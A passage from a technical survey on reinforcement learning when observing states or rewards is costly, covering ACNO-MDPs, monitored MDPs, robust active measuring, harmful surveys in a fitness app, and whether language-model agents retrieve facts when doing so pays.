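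Each figure is based on 250 episodes, so chance alone can change the return of an agent that never looks by 0.02 or 0.03. The returns are therefore weaker evidence than the numbers of looks. Krale and colleagues also found that every learner had some observation costs below 0.16 at which it stopped looking. They suggest that when looking and not looking are almost equally good, small errors in the learned values determine which one the agent chooses.

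They also used a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake, where each look reduced the reward by 0.05 and reaching the goal earned 1. When the ice wasn't slippery, all four learners reached the goal every time without looking. When it was fully slippery, none earned more than 0.04. The informative version was "semi-slippery", where the agent always moves in the direction it chose but half the time slides two squares instead of one. There, ATMQ earned 0.75 with 2.65 looks per episode, and Dyna-ATMQ earned 0.65 with 2.95. AMRL-Q earned 0.41 and Observe-then-Plan earned 0.40, both without looking.

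Observe-then-Plan probably failed because its planner, POMCP, handles costly observations badly. A perfect planner with the same learned model would have chosen to observe, so the result isn't evidence against exploring first.

These two worlds have three and sixteen states. On larger semi-slippery maps, the returns of both ATMQ versions fell quickly, though they stayed above zero on maps where AMRL-Q's returns did not. Krale and colleagues could run Dyna-ATMQ only once on each of those maps, and Observe-then-Plan was too slow to run at all.

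The rule for exploratory looks is also crude. Dyna-ATMQ takes 20 looks at each state and action, whether a look costs 0.01 or 1 and however many episodes remain. In the sepsis simulator, which has 5,760 combinations of state and treatment, that could mean 115,200 blood tests.

### When the action decides whether the agent sees

So far, an agent that chose to observe always saw the state. Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study a model in which each action a reveals the new state with probability β(a). They call it an action-triggered sporadically traceable MDP (ATST-MDP). An ACNO-MDP is the special case with two versions of each control action, one with β = 1 and a lower reward, and one with β = 0. Values of β between 0 and 1 can describe an unreliable sensor, or a choice between an invasive test that usually gives an answer and a safer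 one that often doesn't.

An agent in an ATST-MDP can't use rewards to infer the state between observations, because it learns the rewards only when it observes the state, and then only as their total since the last observation.

The agent gets no new information between observations, so each time it observes the state, it can commit to a series of actions to take until the next observation without losing anything. The value of a series is the reward the agent expects to collect before the next observation, plus the discounted value of the state that observation reveals. The agent then chooses between series of actions in states it knows, much as an ordinary Q-learner chooses between single actions.

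There are infinitely many series, so Ryabchenko and Mou assume that d known features describe each state and action, and that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear in them. A table of states and actions fits this assumption, with d equal to the number of entries. They prove that over K episodes their algorithm's regret is at most about √( K d³ / (1 − γ)³ ), apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the rate for a similar algorithm that observes every state. However, their regret is measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation, so missing observations may still reduce the agent's reward.

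Unlike Nam and colleagues' bound, this one includes losses during learning. But it assumes that the agent already has an accurate estimate of how features change from step to step. To get that estimate, the agent needs a separate set of exploratory transitions in which it can see the next state. The number of these transitions grows with K², and the regret doesn't include the losses from them.

Two simulations with six states show that the value of frequent observation depends on the task. In RiverSwim, the agent gets the most reward by always swimming against a current. It learned this policy at every observation rate from 5% to 50%, and learned fastest at the lowest rate because long commitments carried it further upstream early in training. In RiverBalance, the agent has to keep correcting its position to stay near the centre, and it got more reward when it observed the state more often.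 Every action had the same β in both simulations, so they don't test whether the algorithm can learn to choose actions in order to observe the state.

### When the agent must pay to see its reward

A robot that tidies a house can see where everything is but may not know whether its owner likes the result. It could find out by asking the owner to rate each action. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) models this situation with an agent that sees the state for free but sees its reward only if it pays a query cost c. Unseen rewards still count towards its return.

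If the reward function doesn't change, what the agent learns about it stays accurate, so every query is exploratory. Krueger and colleagues first consider a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards and no changing state. They show that the best strategy is to query for a number of rounds and then never again. An agent that skips a query has the same information in the next round but one fewer round in which to use it, so if a query isn't worth its cost c in one round, it won't be in later rounds either.

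Regret grows faster with the number of rounds when an agent must pay to observe rewards. To tell apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ, an agent needs about 1/Δ² observed rewards. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse arm loses only Δ, for a total of about 1/Δ. In a paid bandit, each observation costs c, for a total of about c/Δ². An agent that doesn't try to tell the arms apart loses up to nΔ over n rounds. The worst gap is the one at which the loss from learning equals the loss from not learning. For the ordinary bandit, that gap is about n^(−1/2), and the regret is about n^(1/2). For the paid bandit, it is about (c/n)^(1/3), and the regret grows as n^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, n^(1/2) is 100 and n^(2/3) is about 464.

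Common exploration methods can't decide when to pay to observe. Many rely on *optimism*, which means giving each unfamiliar action the highest value it could plausibly have and then choosing the action with the highest value. This helps an agent that can see its rewards, because either the action turns out well or the agent lowers its estimate. But in any world the agent can imagine, pulling an arm and paying to see the reward is worth exactly c less than pulling the same arm without paying, so the optimistic agent never pays. *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one plausible world at random and does what would be best there, fails for the same reason. Both methods choose an action that would be best if the agent already knew the world, in which case it would have nothing to learn by paying to observe.

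A myopic rule fails too, because one more reward rarely changes which arm looks best. One listen was worthless in the tiger problem for the same reason. Krueger and colleagues propose a "mind-changing cost heuristic", in which the agent estimates m̂, the number of consecutive queries it would take for the runner-up to draw level with its current favourite. It queries if their total cost, c · m̂, is less than a constant times the loss it expects from committing to the favourite for all the remaining rounds, and otherwise it commits. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with c = 2 and c = 50, this heuristic never quite came first, but it performed more consistently across the two query costs than its rivals did.

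When actions change the state, the agent also has to decide where to ask. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so learning the reward for being there can't improve any choice. Since the agent sees states for free, it can learn the layout of its world first and save its queries for places where the answer would matter. Krueger and colleagues suggest querying a state and action about

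N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

times, where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated gain per episode from knowing that reward, and k is a constant. With k = 1, c = 1 and a gain of 0.01 per episode, the agent should ask ten times if 1,000 episodes remain and once if 100 remain. Dyna-ATMQ's fixed 20 looks have no such dependence on the price or the time left.

The formula values each reward observation separately, although one observation can change the value of the next. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) treats the problem as a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, which makes the agent's beliefs about the unknown rewards part of the state. A tree search can then follow what the agent would do after each possible observation, but this takes much more computation.

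Human feedback fits the model imperfectly. Krueger and colleagues assume that the answer comes immediately and concerns only the current action. But a person who has to be ready to answer at any moment gives up time even when the agent asks nothing, and a fast-moving agent can't wait for a reply.

### Rewards that depend on a monitor

Paying isn't always enough to see a reward, since the owner may be out or a sensor may cover only one room. A *monitored MDP*, or Mon-MDP, represents this with a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and costs. At each step the monitor shows the agent either the true reward or ⊥, which means the reward is hidden. The agent tries to maximise all its rewards, seen and unseen, minus the cost of monitoring.

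*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show how optimism can fail when an agent must act to see its rewards. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to learn this. An optimistic agent gives both coins the same high value and takes the nearer one. Since it doesn't see the reward, it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin.

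Giving the agent a learned model of the rewards doesn't solve this by itself, because the model needs observed rewards and the agent's mistaken values keep it away from the button. Parisi and colleagues break the circle by choosing where to explore without reference to rewards at all. At each time t the agent finds the combination of state and action that it has visited least, and calculates

β = log t / N

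where N is the number of visits to that combination. If β is above a threshold, the agent goes there. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 1, the agent stops to explore after 10,000 steps only if some combination has had fewer than 10 visits, and after a million steps only if one has had fewer than 14. Exploration never ends, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

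The agent learns how to reach each destination using a separate set of values, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. It can always see this reward, whatever the monitor does. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the best policy if it can reach any state from any other and each reward is visible under some condition.

They tested the method on small grid worlds with five monitors. One hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. With the others, the agent had to ask for a penalty of 0.2, press a button, find whichever expert was available, or take a series of penalized steps in the right order. Across 100 runs of each, theirs was the only method that found the best policy in the great majority of runs for every world and monitor. Even the random monitor led optimistic agents to poor policies. The method is reliable because it visits everything, but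 that means it spends time on places that could never matter.

### When some rewards can never be seen

If an agent can't observe a reward under any condition, no amount of exploration will show whether to seek or avoid it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The task stays the same, but the agent no longer receives the rewards the supervisor would have given.

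Their agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. If one direction leads to gold and another leads to something that could be a treasure or a snake, and the agent will never be able to tell which, it takes the gold. This policy has the highest guaranteed return, though it may pass up the treasure.

Assuming the worst too early would stop the agent from finding rewards that it could see with some effort. So it sets aside some episodes for observing, in which it ignores the task and earns an internal bonus for trying actions whose rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see an action's reward, the main part of the bonus is the highest chance of seeing it that is still consistent with those failures, 1 − e^(−β/n), where β is now a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 5, this chance is 0.99 after one failure, 0.39 after ten and 0.05 after a hundred.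 The agent gradually accepts that it won't see the reward, and avoids the action in its other episodes.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for Mon-MDPs on how many steps an agent can act noticeably worse than this cautious ideal. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so it is twenty times as large when a supervisor answers one request in twenty as when the supervisor always answers. They also show that no algorithm for bandits can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ.

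Kazemipour and colleagues' agent did better than Parisi and colleagues' earlier method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. In a grid world where some squares carried an invisible penalty of 10, it learned to avoid those squares, even when the button revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. An agent using the earlier method kept entering them, partly because it began with random guesses about unseen rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the earlier method would also eventually learn to avoid them if its initial guesses were pessimistic. Giving their own agent the monitor's rules in advance reduced the number of steps it needed by 30%.

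Both methods count visits, so they can't handle large worlds. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaces the counts with neural networks and tests them on a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. Even this small room has more than 10¹⁸ states. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant. It loses 1 for watering a wet plant, 0.2 for watering the floor, and 0.2 for asking to see its reward.

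One version of the robot trained a network to predict rewards from those it had seen, and used the predictions whenever it didn't ask. It soon stopped asking and watered almost perfectly. A second version counted every unseen reward as 0. It therefore seemed to get 0 for watering a dry plant without asking and 0.8 for watering it while asking. This explains why it would ask when it watered, but it kept asking at every other step too. A third version discarded all steps with unseen rewards and learned to ask only when it watered. All three had the same task and the same penalty for asking, so how often they asked depended on how they handled unseen rewards.

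A network can also generalize from plants whose rewards the robot can see to plants whose rewards it never sees. The robot can then act almost optimally in worlds where no method that treats each state separately could learn what to do. But the network may also extend a reward to cases where it doesn't apply, and the robot will never see the evidence of the error. As a safeguard, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward networks, draw N of them at a time, and improve the policy against the k that predict the lowest return. This changes little where the robot has seen plenty of rewards, because the networks' predictions are similar there. Where the predictions differ, the robot acts on the lower ones.

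## What if the agent's model is wrong, or observing does harm?

A clinician with records of just thirty patients may know only that a treatment fails between 10% and 40% of the time, but the planners described so far need a single probability. They also assume that observing doesn't change the state, which isn't true of a survey that tires the person answering it. Dropping either assumption changes the value of an observation.

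### A game against nature

Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, replace each transition probability in an ACNO-MDP with an interval. They call the result a *robust active-measuring MDP*, or RAM-MDP. An action no longer has a single expected return, so they treat the problem as a game against an opponent called "nature". Each step goes as follows:

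1. The agent picks a control action and decides whether to pay c to see the next state.
2. Nature, which knows the true state and the agent's belief, picks probabilities from within the intervals so as to make the agent's return as low as possible.
3. The world moves to its next state, and the agent sees that state if it paid.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, a policy's expected return is at least what it would be against nature, which picks the probabilities in those intervals that are worst for the agent.

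If the agent sees every state, nature's most harmful choice depends only on the state and action, so a planner can work it out in advance. If the agent can skip observations, that choice also depends on what the agent believes about the state. *Active Measuring in Uncertain Environments* (Krale, 2023) gives an example in which state s₀ always leads to s₋, nature decides where s₁ leads, and the agent needs one action in s₋ and another in s₊. If the agent knows it is in s₁, nature does the most damage by making s₋ and s₊ about equally likely. If the agent thinks s₀ and s₁ are equally likely, nature instead sends s₁ to s₊ almost every time, because the agent then again considers s₋ and s₊ about equally likely.

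### The worst case depends on whether the agent looks

Suppose the agent's first action leads to s₋ with probability p and to s₊ otherwise, and nature can pick any p from 0 to 1. In s₋, action a gives a reward of 0.8 and action b gives 0. In s₊, action a gives 0 and action b gives 1.

An agent that observes first takes the right action in either state, so its expected payoff is 0.8p + (1 − p) before subtracting the observation cost c. In the worst case, p = 1 and this payoff is 0.8.

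If nature chose p = 1, an agent that doesn't look would still know it was in s₋ and earn 0.8. Nature does more harm by making the state hard to guess. Action a earns 0.8p on average and b earns 1 − p, so nature makes the two equal by picking p = 1/1.8 ≈ 0.556. The agent then expects 0.444 from either action. A look is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.444 = 0.356.

A planner that first finds the worst p for a fully visible world will get p = 1 and never look. One that uses the middle of the interval, p = 0.5, values a look at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which is slightly too high. Krale and colleagues' planner, *robust act-then-measure*, chooses control actions from the values of the worst-case visible world, but lets nature respond differently depending on whether the agent looks. In their tests on this example, it looked exactly when it should have. It spends most of its running time solving a hard optimisation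 problem at every step.

The agent can guarantee 0.444 only by picking a at random with probability 5/9, unless nature must commit to p first. If the agent always picked a, nature could choose p = 0 and leave it with nothing. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) likewise stresses that the order of play matters in POMDPs with uncertain probabilities. Observing is worth the full 0.8 to an agent that can't randomise and faces an opponent who knows its policy.

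### Too sure of the worst to look

An agent that knows less about its world can have reason to look less often, as an example from Krale and colleagues shows. The agent's first action leads to an unlucky state with probability p and to a lucky one otherwise, where nature can pick any p up to p_max. A risky action then earns 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky one, while a safe action earns 0 in both. Looking reduces the agent's reward by 0.2.

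Nature always picks p = p_max here, whether or not the agent looks. The agent's guaranteed returns are:

| p_max | Risky action, no look | Look, then choose | Safe action, no look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | **0.3** | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | **0.1** | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | **0** |

The agent should look when p_max, the upper end of its interval for the probability of bad luck, is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the interval widens from [0, 0.7] to [0, 0.9], the agent knows less than before but stops looking, because it now plans as though the probability were 0.9 and has little reason to check. If the true probability is 0.3, it earns 0 by playing safe when it could have earned 0.5 by looking.

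To identify such cases, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests reporting both the value of information under the chosen decision rule and the range of values it takes across the probabilities that the evidence allows. With p_max = 0.9, a look is worth 0.1 under the worst-case rule. If p is known, a look is worth the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the range is 0 to 0.5. The price of 0.2 lies inside that range, so the decision not to look depends on the worst-case rule and doesn't follow from the evidence alone. Iskandar also shows that the worst-case value can lie above the whole range, so neither the value nor the range can substitute for the other.

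### When pessimism is justified

Planning for the worst makes sense against a real adversary, such as an intruder who moves when the camera is off. Iskandar adds the case of a regulator who needs a conclusion that holds for every probability compatible with the evidence.

Letting nature choose new probabilities at every step makes less sense when the intervals come from a shortage of data, because the true probability is then a fixed number that doesn't depend on what the agent does. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 paper in which Iyengar concedes that a nature with fixed probabilities is the right model for estimation errors, but says that finding the best policy against it is NP-hard. He therefore let nature choose again at every step, which gives a lower bound on the return.

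Krale and colleagues also assume that nature can change p every time. Past observations then carry no information about the next p, so looking can never improve the model, as it could if p were fixed. Suppose p is fixed, and the agent in the last example looks in ten episodes and finds itself lucky in seven. If p were really 0.9, it would be that lucky in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of ten episodes. A few looks would therefore show that the worst case is wrong, but the robust agent ignores this benefit when deciding whether to look.

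### Acting for the worst, looking for the likely

Krale and colleagues propose *measurement leniency* to encourage more looking. A lenient agent uses the robust policy's control actions and takes every look that policy would take. It may also take extra looks if they are worthwhile under a second, less pessimistic model, such as one that uses the middle of each interval.

When p_max = 0.9, the midpoint of the interval is 0.45. At that probability, looking earns 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 and playing safe earns 0, so the lenient agent looks. It loses 0.1 in the worst case, when the true probability is 0.9, and gains 0.5 if the true probability is 0.3.

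Calculations with the second model have to assume that the robust policy will still choose the actions. In another of Krale's examples, a look is worth 0.5 under an optimistic model because the best action differs between the two possible states. But the robust policy takes the same action in both, so the look would change nothing.

Krale and colleagues show that, from any belief, the lenient policy earns at most Σₙ γⁿ c less than the robust one, because it only adds observations. This is the same bound as for act-then-measure, and it is tighter if the designer can limit the number of extra observations. The proof assumes that better information never makes a policy do worse. That is reasonable for the best robust policy, but the paper states the result for any policy. The program with the fixed 0.85 threshold for deleting folders shows that free information can make a badly chosen rule do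 worse.

### A maze and a drone

Krale and colleagues tested leniency in a winding 10 × 10 maze with a reward of 1 at the end, a small penalty for each step and a 0.01 penalty for each look. A safe action moves the agent one or two squares with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. A risky action moves it three squares with probability 0.6 and otherwise not at all, for an average of 1.8. Nature can multiply any probability by up to 1/α, so a lower α means more uncertainty.

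The worst-case transition probabilities make short moves more likely. Away from the corners, the two actions have equal worst-case averages at α = 0.7, and the safe action is better at lower α. At α = 0.6, the worst case for the safe action is a one-square move with probability 0.83. This is more predictable than the original 50:50 split, so the robust agent is more confident about its position and observes less often.

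In the main test, every planner assumed α = 0.6 while the real α ranged from 0.55 to 1. The lenient planners with average and optimistic models did better than the more cautious planners when the real α was above 0.7, and slightly worse when uncertainty was greater. Their extra observations let them take advantage of conditions that were better than they had planned for. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

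Leniency made no significant difference in a larger test with 39,204 states and 25 actions, where a drone had to fly round a corner in gusty wind. The worst case here makes rare strong gusts more likely, which makes the drone's position harder to predict, so the robust planner already observes often. The robust and lenient planners reached the goal more often than ordinary act-then-measure, but they also observed more. After subtracting observation costs, act-then-measure with worst-case probabilities scored slightly higher than both.

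Both tests used the worst case for a fully visible world because calculating nature's true best response would have taken too long. Nature therefore couldn't exploit an agent's choice not to look, which is what robust act-then-measure is designed to guard against. The only evidence that it handles such an opponent is the small example with actions a and b.

### When the question changes the person

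Good's theorem can fail when the agent's acts change the probabilities of the states, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. For example, a health app that asks users every day how they feel can send better-timed advice, but the questions may also annoy them until they ignore the advice.

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) models the case where observing does harm as an *actively observable MDP*, or AOMDP. Part of the state, Z, is always visible, and part of it, U, is hidden. At each step the agent sees Z and, without measuring, gets an imprecise signal about U. It then decides whether to measure U, which would reveal it exactly, before picking a control action. The next state depends on the current state, the control action and whether the agent measured.

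This model has no fee c, and measuring does harm only by affecting later states. The reward is a known function of the next state, including its hidden part, so the agent might not see its reward either.

This means an agent can no longer assume, as it can in an ACNO-MDP, that what it learns while observing stays true when it stops. For example, an agent that surveys its users every day learns how they behave when surveyed, but they may behave differently when the surveys stop.

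### When measuring still pays

Let V₁(u) be the best return the agent can expect after a survey that reveals hidden state u. Let V₀(u) be the best return if it somehow knew u without having sent a survey, and V₀(b) the best return if it sends no survey and has only its belief b. Apart from a common discount factor, Gao and colleagues show that the advantage of measuring is

Σᵤ b(u) [ V₁(u) − V₀(u) ] + [ Σᵤ b(u) V₀(u) − V₀(b) ]

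The second bracket is the benefit of knowing the state when making the next choice. Jensen's inequality implies that this benefit is never negative, by the same argument that showed closed-loop control is at least as good as open-loop. The first sum is the survey's effect on the future, which is negative if surveys tire people. The agent should measure when the benefit exceeds the harm.

The harm takes the place of c, but it varies with the hidden state. In an invented example, a walking suggestion is right for committed users and wrong for wavering ones, and the right choice earns 1 more than the wrong one. A survey lowers later returns by 0.05 for a committed user and by 0.5 for a wavering one. An agent that is 80% sure a user is committed gains 0.2 by sending the survey and expects to lose 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, so it should send it. An agent that is 80% sure a user is wavering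 is equally uncertain and also gains 0.2, but it expects to lose 0.41, so it should not.

Gao and colleagues also prove that the option to measure makes learning easier. In a general POMDP, the experience an agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With finitely many states and a reward that depends only on Z, the agent can always tell hidden states apart by measuring over two steps, and the experience it needs grows only polynomially. This result doesn't account for harm done while collecting that experience. It also doesn't apply to their experiment, where the states are continuous and the reward is hidden.

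### Fifty guesses at a user's history

The agent knows neither the user's hidden state nor the rules by which it changes, so it has to estimate both together. Gao and colleagues use *sequential Monte Carlo* with 50 weighted particles, each a complete guess at the user's hidden states so far. Every day the agent does the following:

1. For each particle, it draws model parameters that fit that particle's history. It assumes linear relationships with Gaussian noise, which gives an exact formula for this draw.
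2. It uses those parameters to draw the next hidden state.
3. It gives more weight to particles that made the day's visible data likely. If a few particles end up with most of the weight, it draws a new set of 50 in proportion to the weights.
4. If it sends a survey, it puts the answer into every particle as the current state, and gives more weight to particles that had made this answer likely.

The agent draws the parameters again each day, so a survey answer corrects its model as well as its belief about today. If it drew them only once, at the start, repeated selection would soon leave it with a few values and no way to find better ones.

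The agent learns the long-run values of its actions from experience and uses them to choose. It estimates the value of a survey by comparing the best action for each particle's state with the best single action for all the particles, and it includes any later harm it has learned about. This estimate leaves out the benefit of improving the model.

### Surveys in a simulated fitness programme

HeartSteps is a phone-based programme that encourages people to be active. Gao and colleagues built 42 simulated users, each from the data of one participant. Every day the agent decides whether to send a walking suggestion and whether to ask how committed the user felt the day before. That commitment is the agent's reward. Even without a survey, the number of times the user was active unprompted gives the agent some indication of it. Too many suggestions or surveys lower the user's engagement, which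 makes later suggestions less effective.

The original study had no such surveys, so Gao and colleagues had to set the harm by hand. They set a survey's effect on the next day's commitment to 0, 0.010 or 0.039 standard deviations of the daily noise in commitment. They also varied how much the effect of a suggestion depends on the user's current commitment, since a survey is more useful when that dependence is strong. The table shows which policy collected the most total reward in each case, with 50 repetitions per case.

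| Harm from a survey | Weak dependence (0.026) | Moderate (0.119) | Strong (0.191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always ask | always ask | always ask |
| 0.010 | never ask | agent decides | agent decides |
| 0.039 | never ask | never ask | never ask |

The agent that decides for itself was clearly best in only two of the nine cases. When surveys did no harm, it came close behind the policy of always asking, which didn't have to learn when to ask. When surveys did the most harm, it fell behind early because it had to send some to learn that they tire users. Its total then grew faster than that of the policy that never asked. A designer who knew the harm in advance could often do as well with a fixed rule, but the designer of a new app usually doesn't know it.

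With only a few surveys, the agent estimated how commitment changes nearly as accurately as it did with daily surveys, and much more accurately than with none. When Gao and colleagues removed the free clue, the agent that never surveyed earned considerably less.

Another test gave the agent a model that was too simple for the users it met. The agent earned about as much as one with a more accurate model, and its results varied less. The simple model was only slightly wrong, and the more detailed one was hard to estimate from so little data per user. Dyna-ATMQ, the learner built on act-then-measure, generally earned less. It had to sort users into 64 coarse states, and it expects a visible penalty for each observation instead of a delayed effect.

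### Pricing an observation with a faulty model

The robust agent and the survey agent both calculate the value of an observation from their current models, which is a problem because those models may contain the errors that the observation would correct.

In the folder example, suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that a folder is unused, but only 90% of the folders it judges this way are unused. It values a perfect check at 0.1, so it won't pay 2 for one. In fact, deleting without a check earns −1 on average and checking first earns 9, so the check is worth 10. An overconfident language model would undervalue checks in the same way.

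That agent will at least receive complaints about the folders it should have kept. Suppose instead that it gives such folders only a 10% chance of being unused, when the true figure is still 90%. It values a check at 1 when a check is actually worth 9, so it leaves the folder alone without checking and receives no complaints. The robust agent with p_max = 0.9 is in the same position, and so is an app whose model wrongly predicts that surveys drive users away.

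Such an agent can still be rational given its own beliefs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) cites earlier economic research showing that agents may optimally end up with wrong beliefs when experiments are costly. It adds that if an agent's model leaves out the truth, its beliefs can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting.

One remedy is to choose some observations without relying on the current model. Dyna-ATMQ does this with its 20 initial observations of each state and action, and Krale suggests that leniency could serve the same purpose early in learning. A designer could also have the agent check a small random share of the folders it would otherwise leave alone. At 2 per check, checking one folder in fifty adds an average of 0.04 per folder, and after a few dozen checks the agent would see that most of these folders are unused.

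## Do language model agents check facts when checking pays?

For a language model agent, the hidden state may be the format of a data file, the location of a bug or a fact the model can't reliably recall. The paid observation is a file read, a test or a search. According to *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), one commercial web search costs $0.005, about the same as 20,000 output tokens from the small model Qwen3-4B. With a model that small, even lengthy reasoning about whether to search can cost less than the search.

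The planners in earlier sections start with a table of probabilities, but a language model has to judge how likely it is to be right without a search before it can compare the search's value with its cost. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) estimate the probabilities outside the model, write them into its prompt and let the model decide whether to observe. All their experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small open model with a "thinking mode" in which it reasons in text before acting.

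In these experiments a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each observation multiplies the reward by a discount γ. Unlike a fixed c subtracted for each observation, this discount reduces the reward only when the final answer is correct. With γ = 0.8, the discount from one observation lowers expected reward by 0.18 for an agent that is right 90% of the time after looking, but by only 0.06 for an agent that is right 30% of the time.

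### Opening a box or guessing

The simplest of the three tasks is a version of "Pandora's box", a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. One of several boxes holds a prize. At each step the agent can open a box to check it, which multiplies its final reward by γ, or end the game by guessing. A programmer who sees several possible causes of a bug similarly chooses between testing one and going straight to a fix.

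Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with three boxes. Qwen3-8B matched the optimal policy in 23% of games when the prompt didn't state the probability of each box, and in 94% when it did. Stating the probabilities also raised the model's average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the optimal policy.

Part of that rise is expected, because an agent without the probabilities can match the optimal policy only by luck. A comparison with thinking mode switched off is better evidence that the model can reason about the trade-off. Given the same probabilities but no thinking, it matched the optimal policy in only 20% of games. In one game, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without thinking, the model opened the 4% box first, then the 68% box, and guessed the third. With thinking, it calculated that guessing the 68% box was worth 0.68 and opening it first was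 worth only 0.192, so it guessed.

The main text of the paper gives a one-line rule for optimal play, which is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above γ and to open it otherwise. This rule is wrong for more than two boxes. The paper's appendix has the correct calculation. If q is the probability of the most likely box and V_rest is the value of the game that remains when that box turns out to be empty, then

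V = max { q, γ [ q + (1 − q) V_rest ] }

Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and γ = 0.5. Guessing immediately has an expected reward of 0.4. If the agent opens the first box and finds it empty, two equally likely boxes remain, and its expected reward from there is 0.5. Opening the first box therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35, so the agent should guess, even though 0.4 is below 0.5. Following the one-line rule would reduce its expected reward by an eighth.

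The value of opening a box can never exceed γ, so an agent with q above γ is right to guess. Opening is worth the full γ only if one look is certain to reveal where the prize is. This is always true with two boxes, so the rule is exact in that case. With three, the agent may find an empty box and have to guess or look again, so the rule makes it check too often. This error can matter for a programmer with many suspects. It doesn't affect the 94% figure, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against the calculation in the appendix.

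### Knowing what it knows

The second task uses 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The model can answer from memory or first retrieve a passage of text. If its chance of answering correctly is p_mem from memory and p_ret after retrieval, it should retrieve when γ · p_ret is at least p_mem. Ding and colleagues drew γ at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question, so retrieval always reduced the reward for a correct answer by at least 35%.

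| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model decides, thinking off | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, thinking on | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with calibrated confidence | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The prompt included γ and p_ret in all three cases where the model decided. The last row adds an estimate of p_mem for each question. Ding and colleagues estimated it by asking the model how confident it was and then adjusting that confidence with *isotonic regression*. This method uses separate questions with known answers to fit a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to the share of correct answers.

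The correction lowered the model's *expected calibration error* from 0.618 to 0.029. This error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, taken over groups of answers with similar stated confidence. Since only 22.6% of the model's answers from memory were right, an error of 0.618 suggests that its average stated confidence was about 84%.

The decision to retrieve depends on this number. Even at the highest γ in the experiment, retrieval was worth only about 0.65 × 0.578 = 0.38, so a model that acted on its own 84% estimate would never retrieve. If its real chance of being right is 20%, it should retrieve whenever γ is above about 0.35. Ding and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor way to correct this overconfidence, because a model trained for a long time on a set of questions is more likely to memorise the facts than to adjust its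 confidence.

Still, the calibrated estimates raised the average reward by only 0.010, equivalent to ten more correct answers from memory over 1,000 questions. Chance alone can move an average over this many questions by about as much. The change in behaviour is clearer. The model retrieved more often when the penalty for retrieval was low and less often when it was high.

A well-calibrated model can also make poor decisions. A model that gave itself a 22.6% chance on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't separate the questions it could answer from the ones it couldn't. If it decided by γ alone, retrieving whenever γ was above 0.39, it would earn about 0.26. An agent that could identify exactly which of its answers from memory were right would earn at least 0.36. The calibrated model earns 0.293, about a third of the way from 0.26 to 0.36.

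In a related result, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Scores Are Not Decisions* that an agent's confidence that it already has enough information isn't enough to decide whether it should get more. In their setting, a program goes down a ranked list of tools and decides how many to give an agent before the agent starts work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tools chosen so far are enough, and adding the next tool carries a penalty of 0.1. If that tool has a 30% chance of completing the set, the program should add it. If the chance is 5%, it should stop. The 60% is the same in both cases, so no threshold on it can give the right decision in both.

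Considering only the next tool can also mislead, because two tools may be useless separately but valuable together, like the first two listens in the tiger problem. Feng and colleagues therefore train their stopping rule on the difference between the result of stopping now and the best result from any longer list of tools. In a live test on customer service tasks for a shop, the rule cut the number of lookup tools from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success.

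### Testing a file before reading it

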